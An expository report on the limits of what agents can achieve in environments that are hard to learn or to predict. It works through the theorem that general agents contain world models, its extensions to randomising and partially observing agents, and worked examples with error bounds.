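# Limits on what agents can achieve when their environment is hard to learn or to predict

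## Agents, environments and the two kinds of limit

In artificial intelligence and control theory, an agent is anything that pursues goals by choosing actions, such as a person, a robot or a chess program. What an agent achieves depends partly on its skill and partly on the system it acts on. Some systems have rules that nobody could work out in a reasonable time. Others have simple, familiar rules, but nobody can predict their behavior far ahead. This report is about how much an agent can achieve in either kind of system.

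Several fields address parts of this problem. Learning theorists study how much experience and computation a learner needs. Mathematicians who work on dynamical systems study how far ahead a forecast can reach, and control engineers study how to steer a system they know only imperfectly. This research became easier to connect when Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent competent at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment.

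### A robot and a broken machine

Richens and colleagues illustrate their definitions with a maintenance robot that faces a faulty machine. The robot succeeds if it either repairs the machine itself or finds an engineer and reports the fault.

The robot's *environment* is everything it acts on. At any moment the environment is in some *state* (machine broken, panel open, robot beside it), and the robot picks an *action*, such as turning a screw or rolling towards the office. The *dynamics* give the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action. For example, if the robot turns a worn screw, the screw might come loose nine times in ten and its head might strip the rest of the time. In the simplest models these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier events, and they stay the same over time. Such a model is called a controlled Markov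 process, or a Markov decision process if it also includes a reward for the agent to maximise. Even a small model with 20 states and 5 actions has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities.

A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action from its goal and what it has observed so far. The past matters even when the robot can see everything in front of it, because past transitions help an agent identify unknown dynamics (Zhu, 2026, *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*). For example, a robot that has stripped three screws has reason to be careful with the fourth.

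A *goal* is a condition that the agent tries to bring about. It may consist of sub-goals in a fixed order, and the number of sub-goals is the *goal depth*, n. A repair with twelve operations, each of which must succeed before the next begins, has depth twelve. The *horizon*, H, is the number of time steps the task takes. A task can have a long horizon and a low goal depth. For example, finding the engineer and reporting the fault has depth one, even if the trip takes four hundred time steps.

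The remaining term is *world model*, which Zhu calls surprisingly ambiguous because people apply it to video generators, learned simulators, and even policies that contain a model only implicitly. Richens and colleagues use a narrower sense that makes the model's error measurable. They define a world model as any approximation of the transition probabilities with a bound on its error. If a worn screw strips with probability 0.10 and the model's estimate is 0.13, the error is 0.03. The agent need not store the approximation as a table or a simulator. If a robot reliably fetches the engineer when the screws are worn and does the repair when they are new, an observer can infer something about the screws from its choices alone.

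Under *partial observability*, the agent's signals do not fully reveal the state. For example, the robot cannot tell from where it stands whether the engineer is in the office. Not knowing the state is different from not knowing the dynamics, and Zhu uses this distinction to sort the classical disciplines. If the agent knows the dynamics and sees the state, the problem is control. If it knows the dynamics but not the state, it has to estimate the state from its signals, which engineers call filtering. If it does not know the dynamics, it has to learn, either by fitting a model or by trial and error.

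### Low ceilings, and gaps below them

Suppose the robot's battery allows only one errand. A repair works 30% of the time, and the engineer is at her desk on 80% of days. The best policy is to fetch the engineer, which succeeds 80% of the time. This is the *ceiling*, the success that the best possible policy achieves in this environment, given what the agent can observe. A robot that always attempts the repair succeeds 30% of the time, so its *gap to the ceiling* is 50 percentage points. Better learning could close this gap but could not raise the robot's success rate above 80%.

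Richens and colleagues measure the gap with a *failure rate*, δ. An agent has failure rate δ on a goal if its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible agent's chance. For the robot that always attempts the repair, 0.30 = 0.80 × (1 − δ), so δ = 0.625. Their theorem concerns *general agents*, meaning agents whose failure rate stays below some bound for every goal in a large and varied set, up to some depth.

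The term "failure rate" is slightly misleading. Suppose the engineer is at her desk on only 5% of days and a repair works 2% of the time. The best policy then succeeds on one day in twenty. A robot that follows it has a failure rate of zero, even though the machine stays broken on the other nineteen days. A small bound on δ guarantees that an agent does nearly as well as any agent could, but the agent may still rarely succeed.

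Betting on a fair die has a low ceiling and no gap. A gambler who names a face wins one time in six, and no gambler can do better. He already has a perfect model of the die, so he has nothing left to learn. With a combination lock, the limit is entirely the gap. Dialling the right code opens the lock at the first attempt, so the ceiling is 100%, but a burglar who doesn't know the code has almost no chance of doing so.

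An agent's ceiling can change when its sensors do. Suppose the robot gets a camera in the engineer's office. On the 80% of days when she is in, it fetches her. On the other 20%, it tries the repair, which works 30% of the time. The ceiling rises from 0.80 to 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.86, because part of what looked like bad luck was the robot's inability to see whether she was in.

In real systems it is much harder to tell a ceiling from a gap, because both look like failure. *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (Martin, Hofman and colleagues, 2016) considers whether a social outcome is more like the return of a comet, which better data and methods eventually make predictable, or the roll of a die. Its best models explained less than half of the variance in how widely posts spread on Twitter, even with an unusually rich data set that included the past performance of identical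 content. In simulations of a similar network, a forecaster with perfect advance knowledge could do far better, but even small errors in estimating a post's quality sharply reduced the attainable accuracy. The paper concludes that the realistic limit is near what its models had already reached. That may be right, but it depends on a judgement about how precisely anyone will ever measure quality beforehand, and with better measurement, part of the apparent ceiling would prove to be a gap.

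Researchers disagree about how far such limits can be known. The review *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) collects methods for estimating the theoretical limit on accuracy, so that people who build forecasting algorithms can see how much they could still improve. Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, think it is impossible to say whether an open, evolving system is predictable. Past results give their view some support. Forecasts from conventional social surveys had little predictive power, but newer methods that use administrative records, and even children's autobiographical essays, have begun to reach high accuracy. Researchers can calculate the limit for a system whose dynamics are fully specified, such as dice or the robot above, but they can only estimate it for an economy or an election, and new data can overturn the estimate.

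### Learning the rules and predicting the outcome

An agent may not know the rules of its environment, or it may be unable to work out what will happen. Either problem can occur without the other.

| | Easy to predict for someone who knows the rules | Hard to predict even for someone who knows the rules |
|---|---|---|
| **Rules easy to learn** | A room with a thermostat | Pinball; the doubling map |
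| **Rules hard to learn** | A combination lock | A number generator driven by a secret key |

An afternoon of temperature readings is enough to learn how fast a room warms with the heating on and cools with it off. A small error at the start of a forecast also stays small, because the thermostat keeps bringing the temperature back to the same setting.

Pinball obeys known laws of mechanics, but a tiny difference at launch can change which side of a bumper the ball hits, and therefore its whole path afterward. The *doubling map* shows the same sensitivity in simple arithmetic. It takes a number between 0 and 1, doubles it, and drops the whole-number part. A learner could guess this rule from a few examples, but any error in the starting number doubles at each step, so an error of one part in a billion grows as large as the entire range after about thirty steps.

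The *prediction horizon* is the time after which a forecast is no better than knowing the long-run averages. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) stresses that an observer who cannot predict a chaotic system in detail may still learn a useful distribution over its behavior. For example, the doubling map lands in each tenth of its range about a tenth of the time for a typical starting number.

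The only difficulty with the lock is learning its code. Six dials with ten digits each allow a million codes, and each wrong attempt eliminates only one. A burglar who tries codes in turn needs about half a million attempts on average, while the owner, who knows the code, needs one and is certain of the result. The textbook *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) uses a decision problem with the same structure to show why blind trial and error can be disastrous.

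The generator in the last cell is a program that stretches a short random key into a long stream of digits. Cryptographers conjecture that, with a well-built generator, no efficient observer without the key can predict the next digit noticeably better than by guessing. Anyone with the key can compute the whole stream. Finzi and colleagues take this as evidence that randomness depends on the observer. When the generator stretches a 128-bit key into a million bits, the stream contains at most 128 bits of information by the classical measure. Their measure of randomness, time-bounded entropy, counts what an observer with limited computing time cannot predict, and it is nearly a million bits for this stream. A companion measure, epiplexity, counts the patterns that such an observer can learn, and it is almost zero.

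The generator therefore belongs in the bottom right cell only for someone who doesn't have the key. If the key counts as part of the rules, anyone who learns the rules can predict everything, and the generator belongs in the same cell as the lock. A combination lock that releases a pinball would still be hard both to learn and to predict, because the code is hard to find and someone who finds it still doesn't know where the ball will end up.

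The table only partly matches the previous distinction. Gaps do arise roughly where an environment is hard to learn, but an environment that is hard to predict often does not have a low ceiling. A pinball player cannot predict where the ball will be in ten seconds, but can keep it in play for a long time by using the flippers in response to where it is now. This is *feedback*, which means choosing each action after observing the results of the previous ones. Unpredictability lowers the ceiling most when the agent must commit in advance, as a gambler does when betting on a die before it is thrown.

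### Data, computation and the growth of small errors

Three different obstacles lie behind these examples.

The simplest difficulty is too little data. After 100,000 wrong attempts at the lock, 900,000 codes remain, all equally likely, and even unlimited intelligence would not help a burglar choose among them. This kind of difficulty, where the evidence does not yet contain the answer, is called *statistical hardness*.

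A problem is *computationally hard* when the data determine the answer but no feasible amount of calculation can extract it. Wein (2025), in *Computational Complexity of Statistics*, explains this with a hidden group in a network. Suppose we toss a coin for each pair among n people to decide whether they are friends, then pick k people at random and make them all friends with one another. The problem is to identify those k people from the finished list of friendships alone.

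If the hidden group's size k is below about 2 log₂ n, where n is the number of people in the network, finding the group is impossible because groups of that size arise by chance anyway. Above that size the hidden group stands out, and a search through all possible groups would find it. The known fast algorithms, however, need k to be around √n. In a network of a million people, these thresholds are only roughly 40 and 1,000, because the theory describes what happens as networks grow without limit. A hidden group of sixty is therefore identifiable in principle, but checking every possible group is impractical because a million people form about 10¹⁹² different groups of forty alone. Wein calls the three regimes "impossible", "hard" and "easy", and notes that researchers have looked for a fast method in the hard regime for decades without success, but nobody has proved that none exists.

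Agents also face separate limits on data and computation. *Exploration is Harder than Prediction* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2024) considers an agent that receives rich signals, such as camera images, from an environment with only a few underlying states. The agent has to learn which of many candidate rules correctly translates images into states. The number of episodes it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, whereas the running time of the general algorithms grows with the number itself. With 2¹⁰⁰ candidates, the logarithm is 100 and the number is about 10³⁰, so an agent could collect enough experience within a few decades, but these algorithms would never finish processing it.

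Pinball is hard to predict because small errors in measuring the present state grow over time. Only a more exact measurement of that state would extend the forecast. The player already has the rules, so more data about them would not help, and a faster computer would only produce an equally wrong forecast sooner. A real die also obeys mechanics, and its throw is unpredictable because nobody measures the hand precisely enough. The fair die of the textbooks replaces the mechanics with a probability of one sixth for each face, which turns the measurement problem into a ceiling on how well any agent can predict the throw.

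All three are distinct from the difficulty of planning, which can be intractable even for an agent that has a perfect model and always sees the state. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk's *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* shows this for environments with a compact description. For example, the rules of chess fit on a page, but nobody has yet worked out perfect play.

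## Why competence at many goals requires a model of the environment

Researchers have disagreed for more than half a century about whether an agent needs a model of its environment to act well. In *Every good regulator of a system must be a model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) presented a theorem about regulators, devices that hold some quantity steady, as a thermostat does with temperature. They claimed that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system it regulates, meaning that the two have the same structure.

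The theorem became influential, but its proof supports much less than its title suggests. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) repeats the criticism that the theorem's definitions of "model" and "goodness" are loose and that the proof does not clearly establish the main claim. Richens and colleagues read the proof as showing that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must respond to each state in a fixed way. Conant and Ashby count that fixed response as a model, so by their standard a device that does the same thing in every state also contains a model of its surroundings.

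Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a broader theorem by redefining a "model" as beliefs that an outside observer attributes to the system. These beliefs may be trivial. With this definition, they can account for the many systems in artificial-life research that perform tasks with apparently no model inside them.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued the opposite in 1991, saying that the world is its own best model because a robot that keeps sensing and reacting can check the world directly instead of relying on a stored description. Engineers have since built many *model-free* agents, which learn what to do without an explicit predictor of their environment, and some of them control robots across a wide range of tasks. Richens and colleagues accept that this record largely supports Brooks, but they cite growing evidence that such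 agents form implicit models anyway.

Richens and Everitt, two members of the same team, had already proved a related result in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024). They showed that an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned an approximately correct causal model. Suppose the maintenance robot's machine has a warning light that comes on whenever a bearing overheats. As long as nobody tampers with the machine, the robot only needs to know that the heat and the light occur together. If someone unplugs the light, the robot has to know that the bearing can still overheat. Coping with changed conditions therefore takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals under the old conditions.

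The 2025 theorem, from a paper first titled *General agents need world models*, is about new goals in an unchanged environment. It shows that anyone who can give a sufficiently competent agent different goals and watch its choices can calculate the transition probabilities of the agent's environment, which is a much more concrete conclusion than the one from 1970.

### The environment, the goals and the agent

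The theorem assumes a simple environment with finitely many states, at least two actions, and transition probabilities that never change. It also assumes that the agent sees the state at every step and can get from any state to any other by some sequence of actions, which rules out permanent damage. If the maintenance robot strips a screw, for example, it must have some way to return to a state with a sound screw in place, such as fetching a new one.

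A basic goal is a set of target states (or of states paired with actions) together with a time for reaching them, which can be now, the next step, or eventually, with no deadline. Richens and colleagues define a *composite goal* as one or more sequences of basic goals, where completing any one sequence counts as success. Its depth n is the length of its longest sequence. The robot's choice between repairing the machine and reporting the fault is one example of a composite goal.

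The agent never randomises, and its failure rate must be at most δ on every composite goal up to depth n. The definition does not restrict the agent's training or internal design, or require consistent beliefs or preferences.

### How a choice reveals a probability

The proof resembles inferring a gambler's beliefs from his bets. Suppose a gambler knows the bias of a coin and can bet that twenty tosses will give either "at most k heads" or "more than k heads". If k is 0, he will almost certainly choose "more", and if k is 20, he will choose "at most". We can estimate how many heads he expects from the value of k at which he switches, even though he never states a probability.

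Richens and colleagues turn this bet into a composite goal. They pick one transition to measure, in which taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with an unknown probability P. For the robot, s could be "facing a worn screw", a could be "turn it", and s′ could be "the screw has stripped". The goal requires m tries, and in each one the agent must return to s, take action a, and move to whatever state follows.

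The agent has two ways to succeed:

- take action a first, and then get the outcome s′ at most k times in the m tries;
- take a different action b first, and then get s′ more than k times.

The opening action serves only to show which of the two goals the agent is pursuing. The agent must commit to one before the first try, so it cannot learn P from the tries before choosing.

Skill at getting around does not affect the odds. Every state is reachable and there is no deadline, so some policy returns to s with certainty after each try. Once the agent takes action a there, it has no influence over whether s′ follows. For the best possible agent, the number of occurrences X therefore behaves like the number of heads in m tosses of a coin with bias P:

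Pr(X = r) = [m! / (r! (m − r)!)] · P^r · (1 − P)^(m−r)

An observer raises k one step at a time and notes the agent's opening action. The switching point, k*, is the first k at which the agent opens with action a. The observer then estimates P as k*/m.

With P = 0.35 and twenty tries, the chances near the switching point are as follows.

| k | Chance of at most k | Chance of more than k | Better choice |
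|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.245 | 0.755 | more than 5 |
| 6 | 0.417 | 0.583 | more than 6 |
| 7 | 0.601 | 0.399 | at most 7 |
| 8 | 0.762 | 0.238 | at most 8 |

A perfect agent switches at k = 7, which gives an estimate of 7/20 = 0.35, exactly the true value of P. The match is partly luck, because twenty tries are too few to distinguish nearby values. The agent would also switch at 7 if P were 0.37.

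An imperfect agent can choose the worse option only when the two are close in probability. It can pick "at most k" only if Pr(X ≤ k) is at least (1 − δ) times Pr(X > k), and the same holds in reverse. With δ = 0.2 the agent must still switch at 7, because the two probabilities are too far apart at k = 6 and k = 7 to allow a mistake. With δ = 0.5 it could switch at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate could range from 0.30 to 0.40. Even with δ = 0.9, when the agent need only achieve a tenth of the best possible success rate, it must switch between 4 and 10, so the estimate is off by at most 0.15.

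The observer can find the switching point among 21 candidates in about five questions by halving the remaining range each time, rather than trying every k. Repeating this procedure for every combination of state, action and outcome recovers the whole model.

The proof therefore needs competence only at a small set of simple bets, not at every composite goal. Yet a complete model is enough, in principle, to work out a good policy for any well-defined goal in that environment, although planning can be intractable even with a perfect model. Richens and colleagues suggest this could explain why some AI systems succeed at tasks outside their training. Learning a modest range of tasks could force a system to acquire knowledge useful for many others.

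### How accurate the model must be

Each try uses two sub-goals and the opening action uses one, so a bet on m tries has depth n = 2m + 1. Twenty tries make a goal of depth 41. In terms of depth, Theorem 1 of Richens and colleagues bounds the error of the estimate P̂ for every transition:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

The bound comes from a standard inequality on how much a random count can differ from its average. It holds for any depth above one and any failure rate below one, but it is loose. For a perfect agent in the example above, it allows an error of 0.107, although the actual error is zero.

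For a transition with P = 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.105 at depth 51 and about 0.0105 at depth 5,001, so increasing the depth a hundredfold reduces the bound to a tenth. When δ is small and n is large, the error shrinks faster, roughly as δ/√n plus 1/n.

Raising the failure rate δ from 0.1 to 0.9 only triples the bound on the model's error, and multiplying the goal depth by about nine cancels the increase. For any δ below one, the bound approaches zero as the depth grows, so even an agent with a high failure rate must have a very accurate model if its guarantee extends to deep enough goals. Richens and colleagues infer from this a limit on what agents can achieve wherever an accurate model cannot be obtained.

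Rare events are an exception. For P = 0.001 and δ = 0.1, the bound at depth 51 is about 0.007, nearly seven times P, so the agent may not know that the transition can happen at all. A robot, for example, could meet the theorem's conditions at moderate depth without knowing that the machine occasionally catches fire. In 25 tries, a one-in-a-thousand event fails to occur 97.5% of the time, so an agent that knows about the event and an agent that thinks it impossible both bet on "never". For perfect agents, the two bets differ only from about 693 tries onward, when the event becomes more likely than not to occur at least once.

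### What it means for a policy to contain a model

The theorem is about the information in the agent's policy, which determines the transition probabilities to within the stated error. Richens and colleagues add that this does not show that the agent uses the model to plan, or that it knows anything about its environment in a deeper sense. An agent could in principle be a huge table that lists an action for every situation. The table would still encode the model, because an observer could read off the switching points.

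Many researchers look for world models inside neural networks by fitting a map from the network's internal activity to the state of the environment, such as the positions of pieces on a board. The procedure of Richens and colleagues needs only the agent's choices, so it also works on a system whose internals are secret. But it can miss knowledge that an agent has and fails to use. An agent that has a good model but plans poorly may violate the bound on δ, and the theorem then gives no guarantee, even though researchers might find the model by examining the network's internal activity.

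The procedure also recovers the true probabilities rather than the agent's beliefs about them. Older results in decision theory, such as Leonard Savage's, show that an agent with consistent preferences behaves as if it held particular beliefs, which may be false. Richens and colleagues get a similar result if they assume instead that the agent is nearly optimal by the standards of its own model, whether or not that model is correct. The same questions then recover the agent's model.

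### Agents that care only about the next step

Theorem 1 gives no useful bound at depth one, where its denominator is zero, so it leaves open whether an agent that pursues only immediate results needs a model. Richens and colleagues define a *myopic* agent as one that is optimal at goals that its first action must achieve immediately. They prove in a second theorem that nobody can narrow down any transition probability from such an agent's choices.

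A myopic agent needs to know only which action is best, not how good it is. If one screwdriver loosens a screw 90% of the time and another 80% of the time, a robot should use the first, and the same is true if the figures are 9% and 8%. The proof uses an extreme case in which all actions have identical effects. Any choice is then optimal, whatever the probabilities are, so the probabilities can't be inferred from the agent's choices.

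The bets in Theorem 1 avoid this problem by repeating the same transition. A bet on "more than seven times in twenty" compares the unknown probability with a fixed number, so the right choice depends on how large the probability is. A myopic agent may still have a model, but it can succeed without one.

### A test on small random environments

Richens and colleagues tested the idea on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible outcomes from any state. They trained agents on records of random behavior 500 to 10,000 steps long, with ten agents for each length.

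They then gave the agents simpler goals than those in the proof. Each goal offered a choice between a run of occurrences of s′ and a run of non-occurrences. Suppose an agent prefers two non-occurrences in a row to one occurrence, but prefers one occurrence to three non-occurrences in a row. If it chooses optimally, P is less than (1 − P)² and greater than (1 − P)³, so P is between 0.318 and 0.382.

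Agents with more experience could handle deeper goals, and the models recovered from their choices were more accurate. With the deepest goals tested, the average error was 0.155 for agents trained on 500 steps and 0.031 for agents trained on 10,000. The error fell roughly as 1/√n, where n is the greatest depth at which an agent kept its average failure rate down to 0.04. Theorem 1 guarantees nothing about these agents, because every one of them failed completely at some goals at every depth, but in this environment a low average failure rate was enough for the error to fall.

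The experiment supports the extraction procedure better than it supports the claim that agents must learn models. All the agents were model-based, meaning they estimated the transition probabilities from experience and planned with those estimates. The procedure recovered a model from behavior alone, but these agents were already known to have one. A test on model-free agents would have been more informative about Brooks's view.

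Deeper questions also helped little beyond depth 50. For the agents with the most experience, the average error fell from 0.066 at depth 10 to 0.034 at depth 50, and only to 0.031 at depth 600. This is probably because the procedure had already recovered the agents' own estimates, including their mistakes, by about depth 50.

### Agents that randomise

Theorem 1 covers only agents that never randomise and always see the state. Cifuentes (2026) removes both conditions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

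An agent that randomises can shift its probabilities gradually from "more than k" to "at most k" as k rises, rather than switching abruptly. The observer therefore looks for the value of k at which the agent becomes more likely to choose "at most k" than "more than k". This works only if δ is below one half. An agent that tosses a fair coin to choose its opening action, and then pursues that option perfectly, succeeds half the time whatever P and k are. The best possible agent can succeed at most twice as often, so the coin-tosser has a failure rate of at most one half on these bets without knowing anything about P.

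For smaller failure rates, randomising only makes the switching point less precise. With P = 0.35, twenty tries and δ = 0.2, an agent that never randomises must switch at 7, but a randomising agent's preference could switch at 6, 7 or 8. Cifuentes's bound on the error is also looser than the one in Theorem 1, at about 0.19 compared with 0.105 for P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and 25 tries. It still shrinks as 1/√n, so a randomising agent must still learn its environment.

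### Agents that cannot see the state

Cifuentes also proves that the result for randomising agents holds under partial observability, and he calls this "somewhat counterintuitive". Even if every state looks the same to the agent, it cannot be nearly optimal at these goals without information about the transition probabilities.

This is because the goals refer to the true states, which the agent cannot see, and have no deadline. An agent that moves at random will eventually return to s and take action a often enough to complete all m tries, though it may never notice that it has finished. Only the first action requires any knowledge. To choose it well, the agent must know whether s′ is likely to occur more than k times.

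This depends heavily on how the goals are specified. Cifuentes points out that if goals referred to what the agent observes, and all states looked alike, the best policy would not depend on the transition probabilities, so no observer could recover the probabilities from the policy. He adds that the theorem might also fail if slow success counted for less than fast success. We can therefore conclude little from the extension about a robot that works from camera images towards goals it can check for itself. Richens and colleagues had left open what an agent must learn about the hidden parts of its environment, and the question remains open for such goals.

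### Simpler goals

The goals in the original proof are simple to describe but very long when written out in full. "At most seven times in twenty" stands for every order in which the occurrences could fall, and the two options in the bet on twenty tries together contain 2²⁰ sequences, about a million. Cifuentes calls the number of alternative sequences the *width* of a goal, and he shows that goals of width two are enough. These goals set runs of occurrences against runs of non-occurrences, much like the goals in the experiment. For an agent that does not randomise and has δ below one half, he proves that the error falls as (log n)/n, which is eventually faster than 1/√n.

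These goals are much harder to achieve. In the original bet, either "at most k" or "more than k" has at least an even chance, so the best possible agent succeeds at least half the time. But if P = 0.35 and the agent must choose between twenty non-occurrences in a row and some number of occurrences in a row, its preference changes between eight occurrences and nine. Near that point, even the best possible agent succeeds only about once in five thousand attempts. The theorem therefore assumes that an agent is nearly as good as possible at goals that even the best agent almost never achieves. This assumption is mathematically legitimate, but testing it experimentally would take a very large number of attempts.

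### Certifying one transition at a time

Another weakness of Theorem 1 is that it requires competence at every goal in the set, whereas real agents are good at some things and bad at others. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that a broad class of imperfect agents cannot meet any such uniform guarantee once the goals are deep enough. They therefore ask instead how accurately an agent must know one particular transition if it does well at goals that depend on that transition.

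Their goals offer a choice between exactly r occurrences in m tries and exactly r + 1. The larger number is the better choice as long as P is greater than (r + 1)/(m + 1). With P = 0.35 and twenty tries, a perfect agent prefers seven occurrences to six, and also prefers seven to eight. These two choices place P between 7/21 and 8/21, and the midpoint, 0.357, is the estimate. For δ below one half, Lu and colleagues prove that

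|P̂ − P| ≤ 1 / [2(m + 1)(1 − 2δ)] + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

The first term shrinks as 1/m, faster than the bound in Theorem 1, but the second term does not shrink as the number of tries grows. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the new bound is about 0.055 at 25 tries, roughly half the old one. At 2,500 tries it is about 0.031, three times the old one. The new theorem is therefore most useful for agents that almost never fall short of the best possible result at goals of moderate depth.

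Lu and colleagues report a larger advantage, with a bound of 0.67% at n = 100, compared with 5.31% for the older bound. But they use the same n in both formulas, even though n counts tries in their proof and sub-goals in Theorem 1. At equal depth, the older bound would be about 3.7%.

The new method also requires something the original does not: the examiner must already know a transition's true probability, or have a good estimate from a simulator or recorded data, to decide whether the transition qualifies for a certificate. The method certifies a transition only if the agent's choices are consistent with that value, so accurate certified estimates are to be expected. The method is therefore suitable for auditing an agent in an environment the examiner understands, but not for learning about an unfamiliar environment from the agent.

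Lu and colleagues argue that some outside check of this kind is necessary. They prove that when an agent performs badly at a set of goals, there is a false model of the environment in which the same behavior looks competent. An observer who assumes that the agent is competent could therefore infer the wrong model.

Another experiment applied the audit to an agent that planned its route through a maze of 625 cells from an incomplete model. When a key and a door were at certified transitions, the agent consistently fetched the key and unlocked the door by a nearly optimal route. When a pen and paper were at transitions that had failed the test, the agent moved erratically and often got stuck in loops.

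## From the theorem to a limit on what agents can do

If no agent can be competent at a wide range of deep goals without an accurate model, then nobody can build such an agent where nobody can obtain such a model. Richens and colleagues draw this conclusion under the heading "Limits on strong AI", and in a summary for lay readers Richens and colleagues write that their result "places an upper bound on the capabilities of agents" in messy real-world environments. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

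1. If an agent's failure rate stays below some bound for every goal up to a large depth, its policy encodes an accurate model of its environment.
2. In some environments, no agent can feasibly learn an accurate model.
3. In those environments, therefore, no feasible method of training can guarantee an agent whose failure rate stays below the bound for every goal up to a large depth.

Suppose a company had a training method that reliably produced general agents in such an environment. The company could train one, offer it the bets from the proof of Theorem 1, and infer the transition probabilities from its choices. This would be a feasible way to learn the model, which contradicts the second premise. Training a general agent is therefore at least as hard as learning the model, and it may be much harder, because the agent also has to plan. Training could still produce a general agent by luck,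 so the conclusion rules out reliable training methods but not every individual agent.

The first premise is a theorem, although it holds only for the idealised environments described above. The second is an empirical claim, which Richens and colleagues support with a list of familiar obstacles: real systems are open, complex and unpredictable; hidden common causes mislead the learner; data are limited; and the number of possible states multiplies with every new variable. They do not prove that any particular environment is unlearnable. They also apply the conclusion to people. On their account, even if someone relies on quick rules of thumb and never plans deliberately, their ability to handle new tasks still depends on having learned how the world works.

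### A guarantee for every goal

An agent loses its guarantee if it does badly at a single goal. For example, the robot might believe that the worn screw's probability is 0.6 when it is actually 0.35. In a bet on twenty tries, it would then switch from "more than k" to "at most k" at k = 12 instead of k = 7. It would pick the worse option for k = 7 to 11 and the better option for the other sixteen values. At k = 11, it would bet on an outcome with a 2% chance instead of one with a 98% chance, so its failure rate on that goal would be 0.98.

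This robot is not a general agent for any bound on δ below 0.98. Yet it might be good at fetching the engineer, and it might repair the machine as often as any agent could, if the repair does not depend on that screw. The argument from unlearnable dynamics shows only that an agent will do badly at some goals in the class, and those may not be goals that anyone cares about.

None of the agents in the experiment by Richens and colleagues met the strict definition of a general agent, but their average failure rates were low.

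Lu and colleagues think that real agents are generally in this position. They start from the "big world" hypothesis, which holds that a realistic environment contains vastly more possible long tasks than an agent could explore. An agent would therefore be competent in only some parts of its environment. An agent that shops online, for example, may succeed despite being wrong about most of a website, as long as it can log in, choose the right version of a product and submit the checkout form. On this view, asking which transitions a task depends on is more useful than asking whether the agent knows them all.

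The worst case matters if somebody else chooses the goals. An opponent who discovers that the robot believes 0.6 can choose to offer it only bets with k between 7 and 11. The worst case also matters, though less, for a general-purpose assistant whose users bring tasks that its developers never thought of. How much the conclusion matters in practice depends on who sets the goals and how much they know about the agent's mistakes.

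### Measuring an agent against one that already knows

Unpredictability, one of the listed obstacles, does not by itself make a model hard to learn. If a screw strips half the time and nothing visible shows when it will, a robot that has learned this probability has a perfect model of that transition. As with the fair die, this kind of randomness lowers the best performance any agent can achieve, but it does not make an agent fall short of it. The theorem does not limit how low that best performance can be.

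Ignorance of the dynamics, by contrast, counts fully against the agent. The failure rate compares the agent with the best of all policies. If the task is to open a lock, that policy dials the right code at the first attempt, without having to learn it. A burglar who has one attempt at a million possible codes therefore has a failure rate of 0.999999, even if no burglar without the code could do better.

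This makes the standard hard to meet. An AI system might fall far short of a policy with the answer built in and still outperform every person, because people do not have the answer either. The argument limits how close an agent can get to that policy's performance. Comparing machines with humans would need a separate argument about what each can learn.

### Deep goals without long-range forecasts

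The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals it contains, and in the proof the agent can take as long as it likes to get into position for each try. Richens and colleagues describe deep goals as "long horizon" tasks, which can misleadingly suggest that the theorem is about seeing far ahead. A burglar with unlimited time who tries every code in turn is certain to open the lock, so his failure rate on the goal "eventually open it" is zero.

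The bets in the proof require the agent to know only the one probability that the observer wants to measure. Cifuentes showed that the agent can move at random after its opening choice. For example, in a bet on twenty tries of one particular code, an agent that dials at random needs about twenty million attempts to complete those tries, but the goal still has depth 41. The agent never has to predict what it will be dialling ten million attempts later.

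Richens and colleagues excluded goals that must be met at an exact time, such as reaching a state in precisely three time steps, because these would require a high degree of control over the environment.

An argument from long-range unpredictability would therefore have to assume goals that depend on the state at a distant date and force the agent to commit before it can see how events unfold. Even then, if nobody could forecast that state, the best possible agent would do badly too, and the failure rate would not rise. To show that one agent falls short of another, the argument would also have to assume that some agent can forecast better, perhaps because it measures the present more precisely.

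The theorem does not allow for such a difference, because its agents see the exact state at every step and so cannot make the small measurement errors that ruin a pinball forecast. If that kind of unpredictability limits what agents can achieve, it does so by lowering the best performance possible, which is a separate claim from the one Theorem 1 supports.

### How much experience the accuracy costs

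The bound in Theorem 1 can be turned into a rough amount of experience. Suppose an agent estimates each probability by counting how often the outcome occurs. After N visits to a state in which it takes the same action, the typical error of the observed frequency is √[P(1 − P)/N]. Setting this equal to the theorem's bound gives

√[P(1 − P)/N] = √[2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))], and so N = (n − 1)(1 − δ)/2

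The unknown probability cancels out. Since a bet on m tries has depth 2m + 1, the agent needs about m(1 − δ) visits to each pair of state and action, where δ is the failure rate. This is slightly fewer visits than the bet has tries. The agent needs about 16 visits to each pair for depth 41 and a failure rate of 0.2, and about 2,250 for depth 5,001 and a failure rate of 0.1.

The experiment by Richens and colleagues can be used to check the counting step. Their environment has 100 state-action pairs, so the longest training record, 10,000 steps, gave each pair an average of about 100 visits. For an outcome with probability 0.2, a frequency based on 100 visits is off by about 0.03 on average. They measured an average error of 0.031. The close match is partly luck, because the true probabilities and the number of visits both varied.

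The calculation is rough for two other reasons. It uses a typical error, and an agent that must be right about every transition at once needs more data. It also understates how much data nearly perfect agents need. The theorem gives an error for these agents that shrinks roughly as 1/n, and an agent that relies on counting would need visits in proportion to the square of the depth n to match it.

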